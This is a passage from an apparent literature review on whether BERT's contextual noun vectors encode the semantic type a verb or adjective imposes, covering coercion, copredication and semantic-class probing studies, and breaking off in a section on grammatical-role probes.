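Earlier work on word vectors raises a similar difficulty. Asher, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating Type Theory and Distributional Semantics*, studied 246 adjective-noun combinations, such as "heavy traffic" and "muddy bank". Their model, which was not BERT, gave each word one fixed vector based on its grammatical relations with other words in 1.5 billion words of web text. To represent a noun next to a particular adjective, they multiplied each number in the noun's vector by a weight computed for that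 context. With one of their methods, the closest words to "device" in "explosive device" include "ammunition" and "firearm", while in "electrical device" they include "equipment" and "sensor".

The cosine similarity between a noun's original and adjusted vectors averaged only about 0.5 in one method and 0.3 or less in the other. The original noun was still among the ten nouns nearest to the adjusted vector in 99% and 97% of cases, respectively. Adjective vectors generally moved further. Asher and colleagues expected this from Type Composition Logic, since a heavy storm is still a storm, while what counts as heavy depends on the noun.

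Chen and Yavaş cite this study as evidence for Type Composition Logic, but that seems to overstate what it shows. Both methods reweight the noun's own vector, so the result is likely to stay close to the noun. A third method, which learns each adjective as an operation that turns one noun vector into another, kept the original noun among the ten nearest neighbours in only 58% of cases, so the finding depends a good deal on how one builds the vectors. Few of the 246 combinations involve a clash of types like the one in "finish the pizza", and Asher and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study. They also start from the theory and use vectors to supply details it lacks, rather than test it against a theory in which the noun shifts.

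The study is still a useful reminder that a vector can move a long way and keep many of its neighbours. Measuring the movement requires comparing a noun with itself in different contexts, which Chen and Yavaş rule out by excluding links between occurrences of the same noun.

Liu and Chersoni (2022), in *Exploring Nominal Coercion in Semantic Spaces with Static and Contextualized Word Embeddings*, made this comparison for a different kind of coercion, in which a noun for a countable animal refers to a substance ("There is rabbit in my soup") or a noun for a substance refers to countable servings ("Two wines at table four!"). They took sentences from the British National Corpus and computed the rank correlation between BERT's vectors for the same noun in pairs of sentences. For usually uncountable nouns, the average correlation was 0.55 when the noun was uncountable in both sentences and 0.39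 when it was countable in one of them. For usually countable nouns, the corresponding figures were 0.46 and 0.36.

So BERT's noun vectors change under this kind of coercion. Chen and Yavaş believe their study is the first to examine coercion in a model's vectors instead of its word predictions, but Liu and Chersoni had already done so for this narrower case. The change may reflect grammar as well as meaning, because Liu and Chersoni identified countable uses by words such as "a" and "every" or by a plural ending, and uncountable uses partly by words such as "much". Their result shows that a noun's vectors become less alike, but not that the noun moves towards the type its context requires.

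### A type can be present without affecting the neighbours

Neighbours reflect whatever has the largest effect on distance. Suppose that every noun vector had two parts at right angles to each other, a lexical part of length 3 and a contextual part of length 1, and that different types within each part were also at right angles. "Pizza" in "finished the pizza" would have a food direction in its lexical part and an activity direction in its contextual part. Its similarity to two ordinary noun vectors would be:

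- "rice" in "ate the rice" (food in both parts): (3 × 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.9
- "meeting" in "attended the meeting" (activity in both parts): (0 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.1

The vector for "pizza" could record the food type in one part and the activity, perfectly, in another, which would count as separate records of the two types. But if the sample contained enough food sentences, all ten neighbours of "pizza" would be foods and the contextual share would be zero, so the neighbour method would miss the record of the activity.

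Real networks can have this kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one easy and one hard.

The network computed both features, but in the layer just before its output the vectors clustered clearly only by the easy one, and the hard one had no clear influence on the directions in which the vectors varied most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that two networks that perform the same complex computation can look less similar to each other than each does to a network that computes only simple features. These are small artificial networks, and nobody has shown that BERT treats lexical type as the easy feature and contextual type as the hard one, but a contextual share of 17% does not rule that out.

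A few of BERT's 768 dimensions can also dominate cosine similarity, so Liu and Chersoni used rank correlation. Yavas and colleagues instead subtracted the average vector and removed the single direction along which the vectors varied most. This lowered the average similarity of words with the same supersense from 0.33 to 0.04, so most of the original similarity came from something the vectors shared regardless of meaning. The order of the neighbours may change much less than the similarities. When the researchers used cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the correction raised accuracy only from 63.2% to 63.6%. Chen and Yavaş used the uncorrected vectors, and repeating their counts with corrected ones would show whether the correction changes the results.

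Masked vectors avoid competition from the noun, but they measure what BERT infers when it has to guess the noun. The contextual share of 36% shows that BERT can then infer something about the required type. When "pizza" is visible, BERT doesn't have to guess, so it may leave that information in the vector for "finished" or never compute it in the same form. Masking the noun also changes the vectors of the surrounding words, which can no longer draw on it. Even the lexical share of 18% in masked coercion sentences has to come from other words, such as "gulps" in the sentence about finishing off a bottle. Finding out whether the visible noun's vector contains the contextual type requires training a classifier on that vector.

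## Classifiers for the semantic class of a word in context

Lengthening word vectors can help a trained classifier but hurt a nearest-neighbour one. *Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019) used static vectors, which are the same in every sentence, to predict which of 34 broad classes, such as food or person, each word belonged to. Lengthening the vectors from 100 to 400 numbers raised the score of a small neural network from 0.773 to 0.786 (1 is perfect) but lowered that of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 0.738 to 0.727. The paper attributes the drop to longer vectors storing more peculiarities of individual words, which then affect the distances between vectors. This may apply even more to BERT's vectors, which are longer still.

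In an early and very large study, *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained such classifiers on BERT's vectors. Chen and Yavaş cite it as one of the few studies of whether a language model's vectors contain semantic types. It is good evidence that they do, but it is about how BERT distinguishes the meanings of an ambiguous word, which is a different problem from the one in "I finished the pizza".

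### Wikipedia links as labels

The labels come from Wikipedia's links. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues labelled an occurrence of "apple" as food if an editor had linked it to the page about the fruit, and as organization if the link went to the company. They began with 113 classes but kept the 34 broadest, because the finer ones would have labelled every mention of Karl Marx as both author and politician, even when the sentence was about only one of those roles. The resulting text has more than 550 million tokens, over 17 million of them labelled.

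Zhao and colleagues used at most 100 sentences for each combination of a word and a class, because some combinations have far more, such as "France" as a location, with 98,582. They trained a separate classifier for each class at each of BERT's twelve layers to predict whether a word has that class in a given sentence. In "Apple stock rises", the organization classifier should output yes and the food classifier no. "Airheads" is the name of both a candy and a film, so "she eats airheads" is a positive example for food and a negative one for art.

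Each classifier first turns the noun vector v into 1,024 intermediate numbers, the "hidden layer", and then computes a score for yes and a score for no:

h = max(0, W₁v + b₁)

scores = W₂h + b₂

This classifier can detect patterns that a single weighted sum would miss because it sets negative values in h to zero. It is also large, with about 790,000 trainable parameters.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated combinations of word and class, not single sentences, so that frequent words would not dominate. A classifier was correct on a combination if it was right in at least half of the sentences. "Airheads" as a film occurs in 47 sentences, so the art classifier needed 24. A classifier that just passes this threshold gets the same credit as a perfect one, and the results are therefore not the share of sentences classified correctly. The final measure pools the decisions of all 34 classifiers:

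F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct yes answers, FP the number of wrong yes answers, and FN the number of times a classifier should have answered yes but didn't. Correct no answers don't count, which makes sense because most classifiers should answer no to most words. But pooling gives common classes more weight. People, locations and organizations make up 62% of the 77,706 combinations in the test data, and foods 0.6%.

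### What the simpler vectors scored

Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to compare BERT's vectors with several simpler kinds. Static vectors cannot distinguish "Apple" the company from "apple" the fruit, so the classifier had to name every class a word has. When the vectors depended on the sentence, it had to name the word's class in that sentence.

| Task | Vectors | F1 on test data |
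|---|---|---|
| Name all of a word's classes | Random numbers | 0.267 |
| | fastText (static) | 0.626 |
| | BERT's input vectors | 0.652 |
| | GloVe (static) | 0.680 |
| | Static vectors trained on the labelled Wikipedia text | 0.787 |
| | BERT's vectors, averaged over a word's sentences (best layer) | 0.809 |
| Name the class in one sentence | Random vectors, averaged over the sentence | 0.630 |
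| | BERT's input vectors, averaged over the sentence | 0.670 |
| | fastText vectors, averaged over the sentence | 0.707 |
| | BERT, layer 0 | 0.645 |
| | BERT, layer 1 | 0.688 |
| | BERT, layer 11 | 0.831 |

The random vectors show how well a classifier can do when its input contains no information about meaning. Their score is about the same as the 0.273 that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got by guessing according to how common each class is. The static vectors show how well a word's classes can be predicted from the words that tend to appear near it. BERT's input vectors, taken before any layer has used the context, do no better than the static vectors.

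Averaging the vectors of all the words in a sentence combines a word with its context but ignores word order. It shows how well a classifier can do using only which words are present, without BERT's attention. Even random vectors score 0.630 when averaged this way. A random vector still identifies its word, and context words such as "album" or "river" presumably recur in the training and test sentences, so a classifier can learn which of them tend to accompany each class. BERT's best layer scores 0.16 higher than the average of BERT's input vectors, but only 0.12 higher than the average of fastText vectors.

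### Which layers and how much context

The layers are numbered from 0 to 11, and layer 0 has already used the context once. The step from layer 0 to layer 1 adds four points, more than any later step. The gains then shrink, and the last three layers together add less than one point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strongest effects of context occur in the lower layers, and that the top two layers mainly serve BERT's training task of predicting hidden words. Their first claim holds for single steps, but the score rises by almost 14 points between layers 1 and 8, so most of the improvement comes after the first step. Layers 8 to 11, the four that Chen and Yavaş averaged, all score between 0.824 and 0.831. Averaging them probably loses little information about a word's class in this sense, though a type that only the context requires might behave differently.

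In another experiment, BERT received only the labelled word and up to 32 words on each side of it. Every layer did badly with the labelled word alone. Adding two to four words on each side brought most of the improvement, and more words helped only a little. Higher layers made better use of the wider windows. Results for the averaged input vectors got slightly worse with 16 or 32 words on each side, presumably because averaging diluted the words that mattered.

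One example is "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", where "Zande" could name a people or their language. The classifier mislabeled "Zande" without context but labeled it correctly when given two words on each side, which include "speak". Zhao and colleagues describe this as a selectional restriction, since one speaks a language.

The classifier also made two kinds of error. It missed the class of "glutamate", biology, even though the sentence mentioned brain development. BERT splits this word into four pieces. The classifier also failed on "Goodfellas" in "he had been in Goodfellas", where neither the context nor BERT's input vector for the name shows that it is a film.

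### Could the classifiers have memorised the words?

Classifiers this large could memorise many words and their classes, so the split between training and test data matters. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues randomly assigned 44,250 words to a training set and 44,250 to a test set. In each set, half of the words have one class and half have several. Zhao and colleagues kept this split, so no test word appears in the training data. The score of 0.267 with random vectors supports this, because a classifier could have memorised the test words' vectors and scored much higher if those words had also appeared in training.

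A held-out word can still resemble a training word. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes another language model for WordNet categories, notes that a random split can put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, and repeats its test with such variants kept together. The Wikipedia text is all in lower case, so capitals aren't a problem here, but singulars and plurals could be. Names are probably a bigger concern, because each full name counts as one word in the data. Two people called Patrick can therefore be split between training and test, even though their names share a word piece that suggests a person.

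Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, ran a smaller test that includes ordinary nouns such as "car" and "baby". They used 2,760 sentences, mostly from the Brown corpus of American English, and six abstract classes, including biological objects and information objects. A small neural network using BERT's vectors for single words reached 64% accuracy. Guessing would give 17%, and the network scored 26 points lower when the labels were assigned at random. The 64% doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' higher figure, because the task is different and has far less training data. But Jullien and colleagues don't mention keeping test words out of the training data, so some of the accuracy may come from the network memorising words.

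### What the averaged vectors contain

Averaging BERT's vectors for a word over many sentences gave the best score, 0.809, for naming all of the word's classes. Zhao and colleagues take this to suggest that BERT's strong performance may come mainly from its powerful learning architecture, and less from representing each word in its context. The scores of 0.809 and 0.831 are for different tasks, so the small gap between them is not good evidence for this explanation.

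On the task of naming the class in one sentence, consider a classifier that knows every word perfectly, ignores the context and always gives a word the same single class. It can be right on only one combination per word:

44,250 / 77,706 = 57%

A classifier that ignored context could answer yes to every class a word has, but it would give at least one wrong yes in every sentence with an ambiguous word. BERT's score of 0.831 must therefore depend a good deal on context. These data test the use of context better than the sentences that Chen and Yavaş collected, where ignoring the context would give the right contextual type in 93.6% of cases.

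Averaging a word's vectors removes much of what is specific to each sentence but keeps what the sentences have in common, so the averaged vector doesn't necessarily measure lexical type. If most sentences about pizza require a food, the average will indicate food even if each vector recorded only what its own sentence required. The score of 0.809 shows that BERT's vectors contain stable information about a word's classes, but not whether that information comes from the noun or from the contexts in which it usually appears.

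### Choosing a meaning and imposing a type

In "Apple juice is healthy", the context selects a meaning that "apple" already has. In "I finished the pizza", the verb requires an activity, but "pizza" has no meaning that names one. A Wikipedia label would be "food" whether someone ate the pizza or finished it, because "pizza" would link to the same page in both cases. A classifier could therefore get every label right by predicting the class of the noun's intended meaning, without detecting the activity.

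Even where a verb's requirement helps, as in "speak Zande", it agrees with one of the noun's own meanings, so the sentence is a match once the context has settled which meaning is intended. Some of the Wikipedia sentences are surely mismatches. If an editor linked "France" to the country's page in "France declared war", the label would be "location", although the verb requires people or a government. A classifier that answered "organization" would have picked up something about the contextual type, but its answer would be scored as an error. Chen and Yavaş instead kept each noun's meaning constant while the type its context requires could vary.

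Not everyone accepts this distinction. *A Compositional Treatment of Polysemous Arguments in Categorial Grammar* treats coercion as a choice from a set of interpretations. "BMW", for example, can refer to a company, a car, a building, a group of people or a process. *When combinatorial processing results in reconceptualization* describes both positions for pairs like "The girl read Dickens" and "The girl met Dickens". Either a rule changes the meaning of "Dickens" from the author to his books, or the entry for "Dickens" allows several meanings and the context selects one. If the second view is right, "pizza" after "finished" is more like "airheads" after "eats", and the Wikipedia results are more relevant to coercion.

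Some differences still matter for a model that learns from text. *Impact of Target Word and Context on End-to-End Metonymy Detection* (2021) points out that new dictionary senses develop slowly, whereas a metonymy can stand for almost anything related to the word's usual meaning, including something new. BERT can learn from many examples that "larch" is a tree and, in the Wikipedia data, also a programming language, but it can't have learned a separate meaning of this kind for every noun that can be the object of "finish". People also seem to do extra work in coercion. According to *Processing of Complement Coercion With Aspectual Verbs in Mandarin Chinese*, earlier experiments found that readers take longer over "the memo" after verbs like "began" than after "typed" or "read". Researchers disagree about the reason, and the delay does not show whether the noun's own meaning changes.

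Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers that could be applied to coercion, but they report no such test. Each class has its own classifier, so the food and event classifiers could both give positive results for "pizza" after "finished". That would be interesting, but a negative result from the event classifier would be hard to interpret. Its training examples were mostly nouns that name events themselves, and BERT might represent an activity required by the sentence in a different form.

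In another experiment, they trained BERT further to label parts of speech and then applied the original layer 11 classifiers to the changed vectors. The score on the development data fell from 0.835 to 0.072. New classifiers trained on the changed vectors reached 0.735, so most of the information was still there, but the old classifiers could no longer detect it. A fair test of contextual type would therefore need classifiers trained on labels for what the context requires.

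## Classifiers for the type that a verb or adjective selects

In *Identifying Semantic Argument Types in Predication and Copredication Contexts* (2023), Yavas, Kallmeyer and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the type that a predicate targets in its argument. "Soup" is labelled as food in "I ate my soup" and as an event in "I finished my soup". This label is close to the contextual type, but it depends only on a single verb or adjective, not on the rest of the sentence. Most of the same researchers had tried the method on Italian in a 2022 pilot, *Automatic Detection of Copredication using Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Yavaş, Ricchiardi and colleagues). The classifiers scored well on ordinary sentences but often failed on nouns such as "lunch", which is both a food and an event.

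### Labels from a collection of verb patterns

The labels for verbs come from *T-PAS* (Jezek, Magnini and colleagues, 2014), which collects patterns for 1,000 Italian verbs from web text. For each verb, an analyst read a sample of 250 lines, sorted them by the verb's meaning and wrote a pattern for each meaning. "Arrestare" has one pattern for arresting a human and another for stopping a process. The patterns use about 230 types arranged in a hierarchy, in which a flying vehicle is a vehicle and a vehicle is an artifact.

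When a second analyst repeated the work for 50 verbs, the two analysts grouped the sentences fairly similarly, with a score of 0.77, where 1 means identical groups. But the second analyst distinguished an average of 6.68 patterns per verb, while the first distinguished only 3.82. They evidently agreed more about a verb's main uses than about how finely to divide the rest.

T-PAS assigns semantic types to patterns rather than to the nouns in individual sentences. Della Moretta, Feltracco and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Methodology for Semantic Type Tagging of Argument Positions*, explain that each sentence is labelled only with the number of its pattern. In "The loudspeaker announced the arrival of the train", the pattern still gives the subject's type as human, because "announce" normally takes a human subject. A label for contextual type should likewise give the type that the verb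 selects, even when the noun has a different type.

However, analysts could treat a mismatch in two ways. For "I reached the traffic light", one analyst kept "location" as the object's type and marked the traffic light as an anomaly. The other widened the pattern to accept physical objects, so the sentence no longer counted as a mismatch. The analysts also inferred each type from the nouns that usually fill the position, so the noun probably has the required type in most sentences. Yavas and colleagues do not report how many of their sentences are mismatches, or whether they kept those marked as anomalies.

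### Joining the predicate's vector to the noun's

Each type had its own yes-or-no classifier, because a predicate can target two types at once. "He wrote a lot of books", for example, concerns both physical objects and information. For each sentence, the input was the vector of the verb or adjective joined end to end with the vector of the noun. Both vectors were averaged over the last four layers and had 768 numbers each, so the input had 1,536.

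The classifiers are support vector machines, which compare a new vector x with selected training examples xᵢ:

score(x) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a positive training example and −1 for a negative one, aᵢ is a learned weight, b is a learned constant, and γ sets how quickly the similarity K falls as the distance grows. A positive score means yes. Since x consists of a predicate vector p and a noun vector n, the similarity splits into two factors:

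K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖p − pᵢ‖²) × exp(−γ‖n − nᵢ‖²)

A training example therefore has the most influence when both its predicate and its noun resemble those in the new example. The formula doesn't give the predicate priority over the noun, even though the predicate is supposed to determine the label.

Logistic regression, a simpler method, did almost as well. On Italian verbs its scores were within 0.01 of the support vector machine's for every type. It computes:

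score = w_p · p + w_n · n + b

This adds a contribution from the predicate's vector to one from the noun's. The near tie suggests that the classifiers did not need to combine the two vectors in a more complicated way, although BERT's layers had already mixed some information between them. In such a sum, a noun that strongly indicates food can outweigh a verb that requires an event.

### High scores on ordinary sentences

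The verb classifiers learned from small training sets, from 176 sentences for information to 643 for events, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A classifier that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.67.

There were no labelled sentences for adjectives, so Yavas and colleagues created them with an Italian version of BERT. They inserted a mask after the object of a T-PAS verb, where Italian adjectives often stand, and had BERT fill it. They kept an adjective only if BERT gave it a probability above 0.15 and a parser attached it to the noun. They assumed that these adjectives target the same type as the verb. This is plausible in most cases, but the pilot contains a counterexample in "We have a quick breakfast", where the verb targets the food and "quick" targets the event.

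They also tested whether the classifiers transfer between languages, using two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They trained the classifiers on Italian alone, then tested the classifiers for verbs on machine translations of the Italian test sentences into English, German, Turkish and Chinese. Native or near-native speakers had corrected the translations. The table gives the F1 scores.

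| Type | Verbs: Italian BERT, Italian | Verbs: XLM-RoBERTa, English | Verbs: XLM-RoBERTa, average of five languages | Adjectives: Italian BERT, Italian | Adjectives: XLM-RoBERTa, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Event | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Human | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Information | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
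| Location | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |

The transfer worked well overall. Multilingual BERT was weaker than XLM-RoBERTa on verbs, and its lowest score was 0.71 for Turkish locations, of which it missed 44%. The multilingual classifiers did best on English, despite being trained on Italian. Yavas and colleagues suggest that this is because nobody corrected the Italian test sentences by hand. The people who corrected the translations also had to change any sentence whose predicate did not target the desired type, and could replace either the verb or the noun. This probably made the translated sentences clearer examples than ordinary text.

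The adjective scores are weak evidence that the classifiers used the adjective. For the Italian test, the researchers searched a corpus for five to ten typical nouns of each type and their most frequent adjectives. For English, they chose nouns that had appeared only with the target type in the T-PAS data. The noun's own type therefore almost always matches the label, so a classifier could do well without using the adjective.

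The verb sentences raise a similar concern. A classifier could reach 93.6% on the sentences from Chen and Yavaş while ignoring context, and the Italian scores of 0.92 to 0.98 are in the same range. The comparison is rough because the data and the measure differ, but scores this high do not show that a classifier detects what the verb requires.

### Two predicates on one noun

Complex-type nouns make it possible to separate the noun's influence from the predicate's. A dinner is both a food and an event, and the predicate determines which type is relevant. In "They organized a vegetarian dinner", the verb selects the event and the adjective selects the food. Applying two predicates that select different types to the same noun is called copredication.

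To detect it, Yavas and colleagues applied their verb classifiers and adjective classifiers to the same noun. They used the artifact classifiers for food, because T-PAS treats food as a kind of artifact. Copredication counts as detected if:

(verb targets food AND adjective targets event) OR (verb targets event AND adjective targets food)

They wrote 30 positive examples in Italian, half with a food verb and an event adjective and half with an event verb and a food adjective. In 24 negative examples, both predicates target the same type. For example, in "It's depressing to eat a cold lunch", "eat" and "cold" both target the food. They also made a version of the negatives with single-type nouns, such as "It's depressing to eat a cold soup".

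The right answer is no for both the lunch and the soup. But suppose the adjective classifier for events also outputs yes for "cold lunch", because a lunch is an event. This one error, together with the correct answer that "eat" targets food, is enough for the method to report copredication.

Sensitivity is the share of positive examples that the method detects, and specificity is the share of negative examples that it correctly rejects. The table shows both, before and after a change to the training data. The Italian results use Italian BERT, and the others use XLM-RoBERTa.

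| Language | Training data | Sensitivity | Specificity, complex-type nouns | Specificity, single-type nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Original | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| | With complex-type nouns | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| English | Original | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| | With complex-type nouns | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| German | Original | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| | With complex-type nouns | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
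| Turkish | Original | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| | With complex-type nouns | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Chinese | Original | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| | With complex-type nouns | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

With the original training data, the Italian classifiers correctly rejected 35% of the negatives with complex-type nouns and 79% of those with single-type nouns. The English classifiers rejected 29% (7 of 24) and 79% (19 of 24). The classifiers were supposed to identify the type that the predicate requires, but the noun's own types strongly influenced their answers.

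The individual classifiers may be better than these figures suggest, since a single false positive can make the combined result wrong. If they always identify the targeted type correctly, and the verb and adjective classifiers each wrongly add the other type with independent probability e, specificity would be (1 − e)². The English figures would then imply that e is 46% for complex-type nouns and 11% for single-type nouns.

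Most of the single-type sentences also differ from the others in more than the noun. Of the 24, 9 change only the noun, 10 keep the same predicates but make other changes, and 5 are entirely new. In a cleaner comparison from the pilot, the classifiers wrongly detected copredication in "I am here ready waiting for the upcoming lunch, I am quite nervous", but not in the same sentence with "interview" in place of "lunch". "Waiting for" and "upcoming" target an event in both, so only the noun can explain the difference. But the noun's influence may not come only from its own vector, because changing a noun also changes the vectors BERT computes for the verb and the adjective.

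### Retraining on lunches and dinners

Only two sentences in the original artifact set and three in the event set contained complex-type nouns of this kind. The researchers therefore chose nine Italian nouns, including the words for lunch, dinner, snack and picnic, and collected sentences in which a predicate clearly selects one of the two types. They added these sentences to both the positive and the negative examples, in an amount equal to 20% of the training data. Because the classifier is trained on "lunch" with both labels, it cannot infer the label from the noun alone.

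Specificity for complex-type nouns rose in every language, from 0.35 to 0.62 in Italian and from 0.29 to 0.66 in English. Sensitivity fell, from 0.66 to 0.46 in Italian and from 0.83 to 0.70 in English. Some of this is because the classifiers answered "no" more often. If a detector ignored the sentences and answered "yes" at any fixed rate, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 1. The Italian sum was 1.01 before the change, so the original classifiers could not distinguish real copredication with a complex-type noun from its absence. After the change, it was 1.08. The sum rose more in English, from 1.12 to 1.36, but fell in Chinese, from 1.41 to 1.33.

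With so few sentences, each sum has a standard error of about 0.13, so the retrained English and Chinese classifiers are better than chance, but the Italian, German and Turkish ones may not be. Yavas and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline of 0.25 for both sensitivity and specificity. This baseline is too low, because a detector that ignores the sentences cannot do that badly on both.

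The retraining hardly changed scores on the ordinary tests. For Italian verbs, the artifact score went from 0.95 to 0.94 and the event score stayed at 0.95. The two sets of classifiers had nearly the same F1 but behaved very differently when the noun no longer indicated the answer.

The pilot had better results, although it used only Italian and no added complex-type nouns. Its four classifiers, one each for food verbs, event verbs, food adjectives and event adjectives, were between 90% and nearly 100% accurate. On 30 positive and 45 negative examples, the method detected 80% of the copredications. It rejected all the negatives with single-type nouns but only 66% of those with complex-type nouns.

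For complex-type nouns, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.46, well above the 1.01 of the later Italian classifiers. The 2023 study does not explain the difference. The pilot may have done better because it had a classifier for food itself instead of the broader artifact category, and far more training data for event verbs (1,407 positive examples). Some of the test sentences also differed. Still, the gap suggests that how much the noun misleads a classifier depends on the training data as well as on BERT.

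### Is the problem in BERT or in the classifiers?

Yavaş and colleagues suggest two explanations in the pilot. The training data may be biased, or BERT may distinguish complex-type nouns from single-type nouns regardless of the sentence. The later study attributes the errors to the nature of complex-type nouns and how language models represent them, and leaves the details to future work.

Training bias seems to explain much of this. If a noun's own type nearly always agrees with the label, a classifier can label most training examples correctly without using the predicate. The food classifier then learns to output yes for vectors that resemble those of foods, and the event classifier does the same for events. The vector for "lunch" presumably resembles both, so both classifiers output yes. The higher specificity after retraining fits this account, although the fall in sensitivity shows that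 the added sentences did not fully solve the problem.

BERT's noun vectors also appear to vary with the type the context selects. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) wrote short English sentences that each bring out one meaning of a noun, then grouped the noun's vectors from the larger version of BERT by similarity. For "lunch" and "dinner", the groups consistently matched the food and event meanings. For nouns such as "beer" and "wine", the groups consistently failed to match the drink and container meanings.

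They used only two nouns that can mean either a food or an event, with a few sentences for each. But they compared each noun with itself, so differences between words could not hide the effect of context. This can happen when a classifier is trained on nouns such as "soup" and "meeting" and then applied to "lunch", because the differences between those words may be much larger than the difference between "lunch" in "eat the lunch" and in "organise the lunch".

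Copredication is also less clear-cut than a yes-or-no test implies. In *Assessing Polyseme Sense Similarity through Co-predication Acceptability and Contextualised Embedding Distance* (Haber and Poesio, 2020), people rated how acceptable sentences were that combined two meanings of a noun. They rated some combinations about as low as those of unrelated meanings, such as the two meanings of "match". For example, "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and got wet from the rain" sounds odd, although a newspaper can be both an organisation and an object. The ratings correlated at 0.48 with the similarity between BERT's vectors for the noun in the two separate contexts. This suggests that the vectors partly reflect whether two contexts can share a noun, which is not quite the same as recording a type for each context.

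### What the joined vectors leave open

Even perfect accuracy from this kind of classifier would not show that the noun vector contains the contextual type, because the classifier also receives the predicate's vector, and the word "finish" is already a strong clue that the label is event. The study does not indicate that the researchers kept the verbs or nouns of the test sentences out of the training data, so a classifier could have learned the usual label for particular words. Its answer might come from the verb, the noun, or the two together.

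Training one classifier on the predicate's vector alone and another on the noun's vector alone would help separate these possibilities. The noun-only classifier would have to succeed on mismatches as well as ordinary sentences. Neither the pilot nor the 2023 study reports such baselines.

Yavas and colleagues use "I finished my soup" to introduce their task, but they do not report how often the classifiers were right about coercion sentences like it. The copredication test does not fill this gap, because a lunch, unlike a soup, really is an event. Chen and Yavaş avoided complex-type nouns for their graphs, so their coercion sentences would suit a noun-only classifier better. T-PAS could provide more coercion sentences, because Jezek and colleagues planned a checked collection of sentences in which the noun does not fit the verb's pattern.

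## Grammatical role in sentences that defy expectation

In "The onion chopped the chef", "onion" suggests a grammatical object, since people usually do things to onions, but the word order makes it the subject. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, used sentences like this to separate the role a noun suggests from the role it has in the sentence. Their classifiers received only the noun's vector, so anything they detected about the rest of the sentence must have reached that vector through BERT's layers.

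### A probe for subjects and objects

For training data, Papadimitriou and colleagues took 864 subjects and 864 objects of transitive verbs from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical annotations. They ran the sentences through the base version of BERT and trained a separate probe for each layer to tell subjects from objects. Each probe converts the noun's vector of 768 numbers into 64 intermediate numbers, then outputs the probability that the noun is a subject. It has about 49,000 parameters, compared with about 790,000 in the semantic-class classifiers that Zhao and colleagues used.

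They trained one more probe on BERT's input vectors, before the model adds any information about position. A word's input vector is the same in every sentence, so this probe can learn only which nouns tend to be subjects. If it gives "chef" a probability above 0.5 of being a subject, "chef" is a prototypical subject, and otherwise it is a prototypical object. An occurrence of a noun is prototypical if the noun's actual role matches this label. If "chef" is a prototypical subject, it is prototypical in "The chef chopped the onion" and non-prototypical in "The onion chopped the chef".

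By this definition, the input probe is right about every prototypical occurrence and wrong about every non-prototypical one. So low accuracy on non-prototypical nouns in the earliest layers partly results from how the researchers sorted them. Some improvement in later layers would also be unsurprising, because the input probe sometimes misjudges what is typical of a noun, and a different probe might not make the same mistakes. Improvement to well above 50% accuracy is harder to explain this way.

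Memorising nouns cannot give a probe high accuracy on the non-prototypical cases, where a noun's usual role conflicts with its role in the sentence. A probe that has memorised "chef" as a subject will be wrong when the chef is the object.

### The cases that the average conceals

For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from the input to the last layer. For non-prototypical nouns, the probes for the early layers mostly predicted the noun's usual role. Accuracy on these nouns rose gradually over the first half of the network and was high only after the middle layers. GPT-2, a model that processes text from left to right, gave similar results.

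Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so this rise looks much smaller in the overall average. Suppose that 85% of nouns are prototypical, that the probes get 95% of these right in every layer, and that accuracy on the rest rises from 10% to 90%. The average would go from 82% to 94%. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the earliest layers already represent grammatical role. Similarly, a probe that ignores context could score 93.6% on contextual type.

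In real sentences, grammatical cues are often redundant with the meanings of the words. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took the subject, verb and object from real sentences, removed their grammatical endings and showed them in random order to 484 speakers of English or Russian. Participants identified which noun performed the action about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10–15% of such sentences.

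Their participants saw the verb and both nouns, which together can indicate a noun's role better than the noun alone. "Traveler" is a more typical agent than "map", but if the verb is "baffled", the map probably baffled the traveler. BERT could use the same clue, so a probe might be right about a non-prototypical noun because of the words around it, even if BERT ignored their order.

### Swapping the nouns and shuffling the words

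To rule out this explanation, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of sentences from the treebank. "The chef chopped the onion" becomes "The onion chopped the chef", which contains the same words. A probe that relied on the noun alone, or on the noun and an unordered list of its neighbours, would give "onion" the same role in both sentences and be wrong in one of them. In the higher layers, the probes were usually right about both, so word order must affect the noun's vector.

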